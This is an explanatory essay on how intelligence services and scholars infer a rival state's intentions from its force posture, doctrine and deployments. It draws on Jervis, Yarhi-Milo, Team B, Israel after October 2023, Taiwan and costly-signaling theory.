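# Inferring a Rival's Intentions from Its Force Posture, Doctrine and Deployments

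## What an observer is trying to find out

Governments that fear attack want to know what a rival state intends to do. Much of what they can see of the rival is its armed forces, including the weapons it buys, where it keeps them and the exercises it holds. Inferring intentions from this evidence is an old task of military intelligence and a long-standing problem in international relations theory. It is hard mainly because much military equipment is equally useful for attack and defense.

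Tanks can be used for both attack and defence. In May 1940 German tanks led the advance through the Ardennes, the wooded hills of southern Belgium and Luxembourg, that broke the French front. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, cites the strategist Bernard Brodie's judgment that French tanks would have been the best means of cutting off that advance if France had held them in a properly concentrated reserve. A foreign attaché counting tanks in 1939 would have found them in both the German and French armies. Jervis argues that Germany needed tanks whatever France had, because nothing else offered a chance of breaking through the French lines, while France would not have needed them if Germany had had none. But this difference lay in what each country planned to do, which an observer could not learn by counting tanks.

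Diplomats had already met this problem at the disarmament conferences between the wars. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Sebastian Rosato, in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), takes the 1932 World Disarmament Conference as proof that states cannot distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis is less pessimistic about the same negotiations, because most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to a state planning an attack, and a fortress cannot occupy territory. The disagreement arises partly because the delegates were attempting a treaty to ban offensive weapons, which would have to classify every weapon. An observer needs only evidence that makes one aim more likely than another,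 and can look at the whole force as well as at single weapons. For example, a tank brigade deep inside the country with a few days' fuel has the same tanks as a brigade on the frontier beside large stocks of fuel and bridging equipment, but the second is better prepared to attack.

Those two brigades differ in force posture, the way a state structures, bases, supplies, readies and exercises its forces. China's posture toward Taiwan, for example, includes civilian ferries that it has modified to launch amphibious armored vehicles, as Shugart describes in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (2026). Doctrine is the set of principles a state trains and instructs its forces to fight by, which may differ from what it publishes. The "Schlesinger Doctrine" of the 1970s, named after an American defense secretary, called for the ability to carry out limited nuclear strikes on selected targets.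 An indicator is any observable feature or event that serves as evidence of intentions, such as a new railway toward a border that no trade crosses. American agencies compiled long lists of indicators of Soviet military preparations after the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the North Korean invasion of 1950 surprised them, according to The Steady State's *Indicators In Intelligence Analysis*.

### Intentions, and what people confuse with them

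A state's intentions are what it plans to do about the existing order. Its capabilities are what its forces would let it do. Its motives are its reasons for the plan, and its interests are the things it stands to gain or lose. An observer can know a rival's capabilities, motives and interests quite well and still be wrong about its intentions.

A state can plan to attack for defensive reasons, as France did in 1799. Its government, the Directory, wanted no new conquests, only to protect the Republic and the friendly regimes it had set up in Holland, Switzerland and Italy. But it believed that only an offensive could do this, by beating members of the enemy coalition quickly and forcing them into separate peaces. Jervis remarks that the defensive motive made no difference to the states around France. A state's interests are as loose a guide to its plans as its motives are. Japan between the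 wars had an interest in secure supplies of raw materials. Trade could have provided them if anyone had been able to guarantee access in wartime, but nobody could, and this was part of the reason for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia.

Scholars disagree about how broadly to define "intentions." Rosato, in the Belfer Center brief, restricts the term to plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), uses it for a state's foreign-policy plans toward the status quo, whatever the means. A government that planned to draw its neighbors out of a rival's alliance through loans and trade alone would have peaceful intentions by Rosato's definition, but by Yarhi-Milo's it would still intend to change the status quo. The broader definition is more useful here because force posture is evidence about means, and an observer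 needs to be able to say that a rival wants change but has not prepared to fight for it.

Yarhi-Milo sorts states into three kinds. Status quo states want only to keep their relative position. Expansionist states are determined to extend their power and influence beyond their borders. Opportunistic states would like the distribution of power to shift in their favor but do not actively seek it. They may have plans for seizing an opportunity if one arises, but they hold back when it looks like they would lose a lot by acting. Expansionist and opportunistic aims can be unlimited or limited, for example to one province.

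Opportunistic states are hard to assess from their posture. Such a state may behave for decades as if it were content with the status quo when its neighbors are strong. Its conduct depends partly on the observer's defenses, so a peaceful record is weak evidence of what it would do if those defenses lapsed.

### Three questions that run together

An observer may be trying to find out what a rival wants in the long run, what it would do in a crisis, or whether it has decided to attack now. The answers to these questions differ in the case of Taiwan in 2026.

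There is little dispute about China's long-term aim, which is to control Taiwan, an island it claims as its territory. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027, had no fixed timeline for unification, and preferred to gain control without force, according to The Standard's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026). What China would do in a crisis is less settled than its long-term aim or its present plans. American officials thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely, partly because China's military preparations were delayed and partly because Beijing was waiting for Taiwan's 2028 election, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). If the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party won again, China might then consider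 force.

China's modified ferries are good evidence that it wants the option of a landing, since modifying ferries for years to carry assault vehicles makes little sense otherwise. They are some evidence of what China would do in a crisis, because leaders who have an option may use it. They are almost no evidence of whether anyone has ordered a landing.

The same is true of American preparations. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said in October 2026 that the command was still working toward 2027, but stressed that the year was a deadline for readiness, not a forecast of war, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026). A Chinese analyst who took those preparations for a decision to fight would be repeating a mistake many people have made about China. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the March assessment contradicted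 a widespread interpretation of remarks by a former CIA director.

An observer can generally learn most about a state's long-run aims from the slow and expensive parts of its posture, such as what it builds, where it puts its bases and which operations it can supply. Evidence of a decision to attack now has to come from changes over days or weeks, such as units leaving their barracks or reservists reporting for duty. How a state behaves in a crisis depends heavily on the options its posture and doctrine leave its leaders. Before 1914, Germany lay between France and Russia and could not hold off both. Jervis argues that even a Germany content with its borders would almost have been forced into something like the Schlieffen Plan, which called for beating France quickly and then turning on Russia. An observer could learn a good deal from that plan about how Germany would behave once war looked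 likely, but rather little about its long-run aims.

The answers can also change independently. In *Correspondence*, a 2026 exchange of letters over how to study China's aims, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues argue that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, its tolerance for risk has risen as its capabilities have grown. If so, an observer could be right about Beijing's long-run aim but badly underestimate the risks it would take in the next crisis.

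Another reason to separate a state's long-run aims from its conduct in a dispute is that states mislead about the two in opposite directions. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes situations in which a state tries to convince others that its goals are compatible with theirs from those in which it bargains over something both sides want. In the first, a hostile state has reason to look milder than it is, to avoid provoking opposition while it gains strength. In the second, even a state reluctant to fight has reason to look ready to do so. The United States and China are in both situations at once, bargaining over Taiwan while Washington remains unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the wider economic order. So a landing exercise during a dispute may overstate China's willingness to go to war, while restraint by a rising power may understate what it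 will want once it is stronger.

### The security dilemma

In practice, the observer's state is arming too, and the rival is watching it. Jervis defines the security dilemma as the situation in which steps that one state takes to be safe often leave other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding neighbors, but Britain before the First World War had no equivalent way to protect itself. It needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also cut off other countries' trade and isolate their colonies. British ministers saw that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to conquest, but they often overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and merchant ships already were to the Royal Navy.

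Misreading makes this worse. A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that everybody else knows it too, and so treats any objection as evidence of hostile intent. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. Acheson did not say, and may not have considered, that the Soviet Union might sincerely fear the alliance. Governments can just as easily make the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. Jervis holds that the resulting policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the status quo, but helped destroy Europe.

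A threatening posture has at least two explanations, greed and fear, which call for nearly opposite responses. Confronting a frightened state confirms its fears, while conciliating a greedy one encourages it. States therefore look for behavior that would disadvantage a hostile government more than a benign one, and sometimes they make their own behavior easier to interpret. Voluntary steps of this second kind, such as telling neighbors some weeks ahead where an army will exercise, are called confidence-building measures. Jervis argues that inspection similarly relieves immediate worries and gives warning of trouble, although even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later.

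### Jervis's four situations

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two factors. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. This advantage involves both cost and timing. Arms races depend on whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar of offense, and crises depend on whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces at hand. The second factor is offense-defense distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell forces for attack from forces for defense. Together, the two factors give four situations.

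| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | Security dilemma, but states can often find compatible policies |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; aggressors give warning | Doubly stable: little to fear, and aggressors give themselves away |

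Europe's leaders before 1914 believed they were in something close to the doubly dangerous case. They thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilization, and they saw little difference between preparing to attack and preparing to defend. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks the period would have been doubly stable if decision makers had understood their weapons. So the observer has to ask which situation the rival's leaders believe they are in, because they will act on that belief.

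Jervis judges that most of history belongs in the upper right of the table. Attacking is usually harder than defending, but the armies and mobile guns that back up fortifications could also support an advance. An observer can therefore learn little about a state's aims from the types of weapon it buys, but may learn something from the quantity. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain that Germany was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more arms for. Suspicion of Germany was justified, but a state that is merely insecure may also arm beyond what outsiders think it needs.

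Nuclear forces show why it matters whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. In the 1970s, Jervis argued that land-based missiles could either retaliate against cities or start a war by destroying the other side's missiles, so a large force of them was consistent with either purpose. Submarine-launched missiles of the time were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were not the main means of attacking other submarines. To disarm its rival at sea, a state would need anti-submarine forces, which it could in principle do without if it had no such aim. Anti-submarine forces were still an imperfect indicator of intent, because the United States also wanted them to protect shipping in a long European war.

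Posture is most informative in the bottom row of the table, and it matters most in the lower left, where offense has the advantage. Aggression may succeed there, so a peaceful state with only modest defenses relies on seeing its rival acquire offensive forces in time to respond. An observer who misses the signs can usually recover when defense has the advantage. But posture is also liable to become less informative as the offensive advantage grows. If the advantage is large enough, defensive forces become too expensive and peaceful states buy offensive weapons as well. They may want some anyway, to retake lost ground or help an ally. Aggressors also build defenses, as Hitler did on Germany's western border, to hold one frontier while they attack across another. Critics have questioned whether the balance between offense and defense is a useful idea at all, and *Correspondence* (Glaser, Goddard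 and colleagues, 1998) covers that dispute at length. Taken as a guide to where to look, Jervis's claim is more modest than the one these critics attack. It is that posture helps most when attack is feasible but defense is still affordable, because only then do states with different aims have good reason to build different forces.

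## Deciding whether to start from capabilities or from intentions

Intelligence services that cannot see a rival's plans can prepare for whatever its forces would let it do, or they can estimate what it will do and prepare for that. Most services use both approaches, but the one they start with affects what analysts collect and which mistakes they are prone to.

Capabilities are easier to observe than intentions. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, quoted by Yarhi-Milo, points out that large forces live in garrisons that an observer can locate and have to exercise from time to time. George Tenet, a former CIA director, recalled that from the mid-1960s the United States knew roughly how many combat aircraft and warheads the Soviet Union had, and where, but not why it needed so many. Forces also change slowly, while a government can change its plans overnight. A state that has prepared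 for everything its rival could do has less to fear from a sudden change of plans.

The usual drawback of planning from capabilities alone is needless arming, which worsens the security dilemma if the rival had no plan to attack. Planners also cannot follow the rule strictly. British submarines could destroy dozens of American cities, but the Pentagon does not build its forces around that danger. Planners who claim to consider only capabilities have already made a rough judgment of intentions in deciding whose capabilities to count.

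An estimate of a rival's intentions lets a state prepare for less than everything the rival could do. This matters a great deal to a small country like Israel, which relies on reservists and cannot keep them in uniform all year. Ehud Barak, then head of Israeli military intelligence, wrote in 1985 that normal life in Israel would be inconceivable without early warning. Shapira (2025), in *Early Warning Revisited*, cites Barak and a 2019 proposal by Gadi Eizenkot and Gabi Siboni, who argued that timely warning removes the need for constant readiness, which would drain the country's resources. But a state that prepares only for what it expects is unready for a surprise, as Israel was in October 1973 and October 2023.

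Military planners can prepare for a rival's tanks without judging what the rival wants. But policymakers ask intelligence analysts what the tanks are for, and the analysts often base their answer on how many there are. They are using capabilities as evidence of intentions, which is riskier than using them as a basis for planning.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence governments use to judge a rival's long-term intentions. Her study draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials. It covers British views of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and the second Reagan administration's from 1985 to 1988.

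She tested three theses. Under the capabilities thesis, observers infer intentions from the size of the rival's forces, and above all from changes in it relative to their own. Under the behavior thesis, they rely on actions other than arming that permanently use up the rival's resources or limit its later choices, such as invading a weaker country or joining a binding treaty. Her own proposal, the selective attention thesis, is that different observers use different evidence. Leaders notice what fits their expectations and theories, and they give great weight to vivid information, especially impressions from meeting the other side's leaders. Intelligence organizations rely on what they know best, which is usually the rival's military inventory.

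For each case, Yarhi-Milo checked whether assessments changed when a thesis predicted they would, and whether the assessors cited the evidence it predicted. An arms control treaty can help tell two of the theses apart, because observers who go by capabilities should change their views when the rival gives up weapons, while those who go by behavior should change theirs when it signs.

In the British case, Robert Vansittart, the most senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. He based this on Hitler's writings and speeches, Germany's past actions and the militarization of German society. Neville Chamberlain relied on his personal impression of Hitler. After meeting him in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He changed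 his mind in March 1939, when Hitler broke his word by occupying the rest of Czechoslovakia. German rearmament alarmed British leaders and limited their options, but they did not treat it as their main evidence of what Germany wanted.

The British Chiefs of Staff inferred Germany's intentions from its military capabilities. While Germany was weaker than Britain and its allies, they thought it unlikely to risk war, and as it rearmed they judged it more hostile. In April 1938 they estimated that the German army would not be ready for war before January 1942, but Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Starting from capabilities can therefore lead analysts to underestimate a threat as well as exaggerate it, if they assume that the rival will wait until it is ready by the analysts' own standards. The British military attaché in Berlin reasoned in much the same way in November 1938, but he correctly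 predicted war in the autumn of 1939 because the German army would then be at its most efficient.

Carter and his advisers also looked mainly at behavior, but they could not agree on what it meant. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant. The table omitted Soviet military capabilities, although the Soviet buildup would have strengthened Brzezinski's hawkish argument. By early 1979 Brzezinski saw a grand design behind Soviet interventions in Africa. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the Soviets were exploiting opportunities as they arose, and he still thought so after they invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter adopted Brzezinski's view after the invasion, partly because he felt that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had betrayed their understanding from the Vienna summit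 that June.

American intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions by the military balance. In their National Intelligence Estimates, the coordinated judgments of all the agencies, they predicted that Soviet policy would grow more assertive as Soviet strength grew. Agencies that rated Soviet power higher also expected more aggression. The agencies hardly mentioned the interventions that their political leaders were arguing about.

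Under Reagan the two groups reached opposite conclusions. By mid-1988 Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz believed that Soviet aims had changed. They cited the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Mikhail Gorbachev's domestic reforms, but Reagan also spoke repeatedly of the trust he had formed in Gorbachev over four summits. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had met Gorbachev far less, saw the same actions and did not change his mind. The intelligence agencies treated Gorbachev's policy as a tactic to gain time, and did not revise their estimate of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, months after he announced large force cuts. Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, that Reagan essentially ignored the agencies' assessments.

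The selective attention thesis fits all three cases best. The capabilities thesis describes intelligence organizations fairly well but leaders badly, while the behavior thesis describes leaders moderately well. The British evidence is weaker than the American on one point, because the Foreign Office handled political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff had less reason to discuss Hitler's aims. Yarhi-Milo reports that the offensive or defensive character of weapons had little effect on leaders in these periods. If this is typical, a state that restructures its forces to look less threatening may reassure a rival's intelligence analysts more than its leaders.

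Her study does not show which way of judging is better. She deliberately does not assess who was right, because that would require establishing what Nazi and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions were. Outcomes do not settle the question either, since personal impressions misled Chamberlain but seem to have served Reagan well. All three cases also involve Western democracies judging dictatorships.

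She did find that American estimators reasoned in a circle. To project Soviet forces several years ahead, they had to assume something about Soviet intentions. They then used those projections to infer Soviet intentions, without always noticing the circularity. In the 1980s they overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defense spending, which contributed to their overestimates of Soviet hostility.

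### The Team B exercise

In 1976 a panel of outsiders known as Team B accused the official estimators of understanding Soviet weapons much better than Soviet aims. Soviet strategic forces had grown steadily for a decade, and the intelligence agencies disagreed about what the growth meant. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* recounts that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found weaknesses in the official estimate of those forces and proposed an experiment in "competitive analysis". George Bush, then director of the CIA, approved it. Team B, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet objectives using the same data as the official estimators.

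The instructions tilted the exercise from the start. Pipes and his colleagues described their task as finding out "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the official estimators thought, and nobody convened a panel to argue that they were more modest. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints part of the text in which they described it.

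Team B argued that the estimators counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders, like American leaders, wanted them to deter a nuclear war. The panel read Soviet military doctrine together with the buildup and concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win such a war. It therefore saw civil defense and hardened command posts as parts of an offensive program, since a state that could protect itself from retaliation would be freer to strike. According to Yarhi-Milo, the official estimators were divided over Soviet aims in the mid-to-late 1970s, with the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau viewing the Soviet Union as opportunistic and the military agencies, like Team B, viewing it as expansionist.

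The panel's handling of anti-submarine warfare shows how its method could go wrong. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, but it suggested that such systems might already be in service instead of lowering its estimate of the threat. It was so sure of what Moscow wanted that it did not count the lack of evidence against its theory.

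Most of the panel's inferences proved inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235. It also described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, and so able to pay for a rapid military buildup. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, who judged after the main records were declassified that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong.

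But the complaint about method had some merit. The CIA's internal commentary, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but conceded that the agencies put too little effort into understanding the motives behind Soviet military policy. The Senate Intelligence Committee declined to judge whose estimates were correct. It considered outside review legitimate and some of the criticisms valid, especially on technical intelligence, but found that the panel on objectives represented only one segment of opinion.

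Team B wanted more attention paid to intentions, and went wrong largely because it settled on an answer about them too early, though it is easily mistaken for an example of worst-case planning from capabilities. Its overestimates pointed toward needless arming, the error that usually comes from starting with capabilities. The British Chiefs of Staff had started with capabilities, yet arrived at the kind of reassurance that leads to surprise. Each starting point makes one of these errors more likely but doesn't protect against the other.

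### The argument in Israel since October 2023

Before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023, Israeli leaders and intelligence officers largely agreed that it was deterred and preferred to keep governing Gaza. They thought an Israeli operation in May 2021 had strengthened deterrence. Hamas drew the opposite lesson and became confident that it could mount a mass invasion, according to The Cipher Brief's *What Hamas Attacks and Aristotle Can Teach Today's Intelligence Chiefs*. Soon after the attack, an article in The Jerusalem Post argued that Israel had to build its new system facing Gaza around capabilities instead of intentions.

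The Israeli army has since moved a long way in that direction. *This is the most important lesson the IDF learned from October 7* (Yehoshua, 2026) reports that its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, wants forces that can fight effectively even when an attack surprises them. The army has added reserves, holds surprise drills and prepares fire plans in advance. It also controls about 64% of the Gaza Strip, so it no longer waits for an enemy to reach the border fence. Yehoshua accepts the logic but doubts it is enough. An army can rehearse surprise dozens of times and still meet a scenario it never practiced, and nobody knows how long Israel can hold this territory or how much manpower that will take.

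Gabi Siboni and Ivan Barbato make a related case about intelligence in *Behavior Over Mind*, published by the Israeli security think tank JISS. They argue that analysts should begin with actions that demand a lot of the adversary, such as long training or deployments that are hard to reverse, and treat any account of its intentions as a hypothesis to test against that record. Well before October 2023, Israeli intelligence had a detailed Hamas plan for an offensive but judged it aspirational or not actionable. Siboni and Barbato agree that a plan alone proves little, but they think this one should have led analysts to give more weight to any training, rehearsals and engineering work that fitted it, and to explain in writing why such preparations did not make an attack more likely.

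Shapira, a retired intelligence colonel, would still base early warning on both intentions and capabilities, but would add regular checks of Israel's own assumptions. The same plan also counts against relying on capabilities alone. According to preliminary information, the officials who saw it in 2022 dismissed it as imaginary because they thought Hamas lacked the capacity to carry it out. They had misjudged its capabilities as well as its intentions. Hamas also hid some of its preparations, so the record of its behavior was incomplete.

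Other critics think Israel should get better at reading intentions. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, blames groupthink, contempt for the enemy, and more confidence in technology than in cultural understanding. Milshtein had pointed out earlier, in *The war as an intelligence lab*, that many intelligence officers do not know the enemy's language and cultural codes well. Hamas's intentions could be read correctly. In September 2023 the head of the army's "Devil's Advocate" unit, which challenges accepted views, wrote two assessments that Hamas had changed its outlook and would soon attack. Senior officials ignored both, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*.

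The two sides are partly answering different questions. Zamir's changes address how many troops should be ready if warning fails. Here the case for starting from capabilities is strong, because a border force that can survive a wrong estimate limits the damage from every kind of mistake. Shapira and Milshtein ask how to make wrong estimates rarer. Siboni and Barbato's method seems most useful against large conventional forces. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia moved fuel, ammunition, medical support and bridging equipment forward while its officials denied any plan to attack. A lightly equipped force that starts a few miles from the border needs much less of this, so an observer who waits for such preparations may see very few.

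### Matching the starting point to the question

Capabilities are the better starting point for decisions that take years to carry out or reverse, such as how large an army to have in ten years, because a rival can change its plans much faster than anyone can build an armored division. They are also the better starting point for setting the minimum force that must hold a border without warning. Planners still need to judge intentions to decide which countries to prepare against, and they should state that judgment openly.

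Diplomacy has to start from intentions, since a government cannot learn from a count of missiles whether its rival is driven by greed or fear. A government deciding whether to call up reservists this week does best to start from the rival's recent behavior and treat intentions as a hypothesis that each new report can strengthen or weaken. These answers can differ without contradicting one another, as American readiness plans and intelligence estimates about Taiwan do.

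Analysts who assess both capabilities and intentions should report them separately. In one part they might state that a neighbor could send four brigades across the border after ten days of preparation, and that the brigades would probably reach the first large town. In another they might estimate that the neighbor is unlikely to try this year, with a rough probability and the evidence for it. If they write only that the threat is low, a minister cannot tell whether the neighbor is weak or merely content. The difference matters because a contented neighbor with strong forces could become dangerous after one change of government.

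Force projections need special care because of the circular reasoning that Yarhi-Milo found in the American estimates. How many tanks a rival will have in five years depends on decisions it may not have made yet, so analysts can make one projection for a rival that wants to expand and another for a rival that wants only to defend itself. They should not cite either as evidence of what the rival wants. Actual production over the following years is evidence, since it can match one projection better than the other.

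The part on intentions should also state what would change its conclusions. JISS recommends this, along with scoring past forecasts so that an organization can learn whether its methods work. Team B's treatment of submarine detection would have had trouble passing such a test.

Commanders have to help write the part on capabilities, because what a rival could do depends on the defenses it would face. Shapira suggests that they review their main assumptions with intelligence officers. In the Israeli case, he infers that senior officers expected the existing defenses to stop any raid from Gaza. This belief concerned Israel's own fence, sensors and troops, so intelligence officers who studied only Hamas would have had little occasion to question it.

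## Why posture can say more than declarations

Analysts who treat a rival's intentions as a hypothesis need a rule for how much each new report should change their minds. Russian officials would have denied planning to invade Ukraine in early 2022 whether or not they had such a plan, so observers could learn almost nothing from their denials. They could learn much more from the supplies Russia moved forward, because a state that only wanted to hold exercises or bluff would have had less reason to move them.

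Denials like these are cheap talk, meaning statements a state can make without giving anything up, whatever its aims. An indicator is evidence of aims only to the extent that states with different aims would produce it at different rates. Military equipment is therefore not always better evidence than words. If every state on a tense border keeps tanks there, the tanks are as uninformative as the denials.

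### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this test into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. For a rival that may be either hostile or benign (content with the status quo), the rule is:

*odds of hostility after the indicator = odds of hostility before it × likelihood ratio*

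The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the indicator if the rival is hostile, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is benign. The observer learns nothing from an indicator with a ratio of 1, and learns more the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A rival has kept assault units close to the border for years, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that it is hostile. The rival then pulls the units back, which 80% of benign states in its position would do, but only 20% of hostile ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so the odds of hostility fall from 1:1 to 1:4, a probability of 20%.

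Now suppose that hostile states know which units the observer is watching, and that 60% of them would pull those units back to lull it. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 3/4, and the probability of hostility falls only to about 43%. The satellite photographs are identical in both cases, but the pullback is weaker evidence in the second because more hostile states would fake it.

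The same numbers apply when a rival leaves its units in place. If 80% of hostile states and 20% of benign ones would leave them there, the probability of hostility rises from 50% to 80%. If many hostile states would have faked a pullback, it rises only to 67%. Analysts who would find a pullback reassuring must therefore be at least somewhat more worried when there isn't one.

Two analysts can agree on how strongly a pullback counts as evidence and still disagree about the rival's intentions, because they started with different estimates. Suppose both think a hostile rival is a quarter as likely to pull back as one that isn't hostile. After a pullback, an analyst who started out 90% sure the rival was hostile ends at 69%, while one who started at 10% ends at about 3%.

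Nobody has a hundred comparable rivals from which to count the rates, so analysts estimate them, mostly by asking how much a state that meant to attack would lose by taking the action. If the units could return overnight, a hostile state would lose little by moving them, and many hostile states would do it. Fewer would also tear down the units' barracks and fuel depots. The same reasoning applies to a treaty, or to a government's promise to limit its AI program.

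### Four ways to pay for a signal

A costly signal is an action that would be more expensive or restrictive for a state with hostile aims than for one with benign aims. Yoder points out that the burden has to fall on a dishonest sender, while an honest one may bear none. Much of the theory grew out of the study of threats, where the dishonest sender is a bluffing state that would rather give way than fight.

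Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to make a threat or commitment believable. Leaders can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example to mobilize troops. Or they can tie their own hands by creating "audience costs", the penalties their public would impose if they failed to follow through. A leader who intends to carry out a threat never incurs those penalties, so tying hands is risky mainly for leaders who are bluffing.

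In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) argued that this list was incomplete. Quek classified signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the state does later. Sunk costs come early and do not depend on later conduct, while tied-hands costs come late and do. Quek named the other two combinations installment costs, which come late regardless of later conduct, and reducible costs, which come early but depend on it.

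| | **The state pays whatever it does later** | **The bill depends on what it does later** |
|---|---|---|
| **It pays now** | Sunk costs: building a nuclear base on an ally's territory | Reducible costs: evacuating families from a base that may come under attack |
| **It pays later** | Installment costs: guarding and running the nuclear base for years | Tied-hands costs: mobilizing so publicly that voters would punish a retreat |

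Installment costs can be as large as the original outlay. Quek puts the total cost of building the special facilities for nuclear weapons at existing air bases at $384 million, and the cost of maintaining a single NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year. But a government can stop paying installments, so an observer has to judge both how much it has promised and whether it will keep paying.

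Reducible costs are less obvious. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo, its base in Cuba. The evacuation was an immediate burden, but in a war the lives it saved would have offset that burden, so it was worth more to a government prepared to fight than to one that was bluffing. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, and Nikita Khrushchev saw the report just before he wrote to propose a settlement. He had also learned that American forces were on high alert and that an American journalist expected an intervention in Cuba, so it is hard to say how much the hospital report influenced him.

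Most real actions combine several kinds of cost. Fearon's own example of tying hands was President Clinton's mobilization against Haiti, which also cost money. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba put his reputation at stake and committed the navy to an operation that might have lasted months.

Quek tested the four kinds separately in December 2017, in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. They learned what X had paid or would pay for sending the threat, on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

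| **Kind of cost** | **No cost (0)** | **Low cost (2)** | **High cost (10)** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost did not make X's threat more credible unless X could recover the cost by fighting. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal suggests a lack of resolve, because a determined state would have sent a stronger one. The evidence for installment costs is the weakest, since the difference between the high-cost and costless threats could easily be due to chance. Quek's participants also knew exactly what X had paid, whereas an intelligence service would have to estimate it.

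These mechanisms are better at showing whether a state is ready to fight than why. US Air Force General Carl Spaatz thought one of the most significant indicators of Soviet intentions could be whether the country was building shelters for its civilians. Shelters reduce the number of civilians a state would lose in a war, which makes starting one less risky. But a government that expects to be attacked also has good reason to build them, so a fearful state may be about as likely to do so as a greedy one. Team B did not address this problem when it interpreted Soviet civil defense as part of an offensive program.

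### Signals and indices

Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in an earlier book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals are statements or actions that get their meaning from an understanding between the sender and the observer, such as a diplomatic note or a salute. A sender can issue a false signal about as easily as a true one. Indices are features that the observer believes the sender cannot easily manipulate because they are so closely connected to its capabilities or intentions. A general's statement that the army no longer plans to cross rivers is a signal, while the army's lack of trained bridging crews is an index.

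Posture can be more informative than declarations mainly because an army trains crews and fills depots that it needs, whether or not anyone is watching, and would have to give up something useful to create a false impression. But an index depends on what the observer believes, and the observer can be wrong. A rival that learns which depots a foreign intelligence service photographs can leave those empty and fill others. In the invented example, this is how the share of hostile states that fake a pullback might rise from 20% to 60%.

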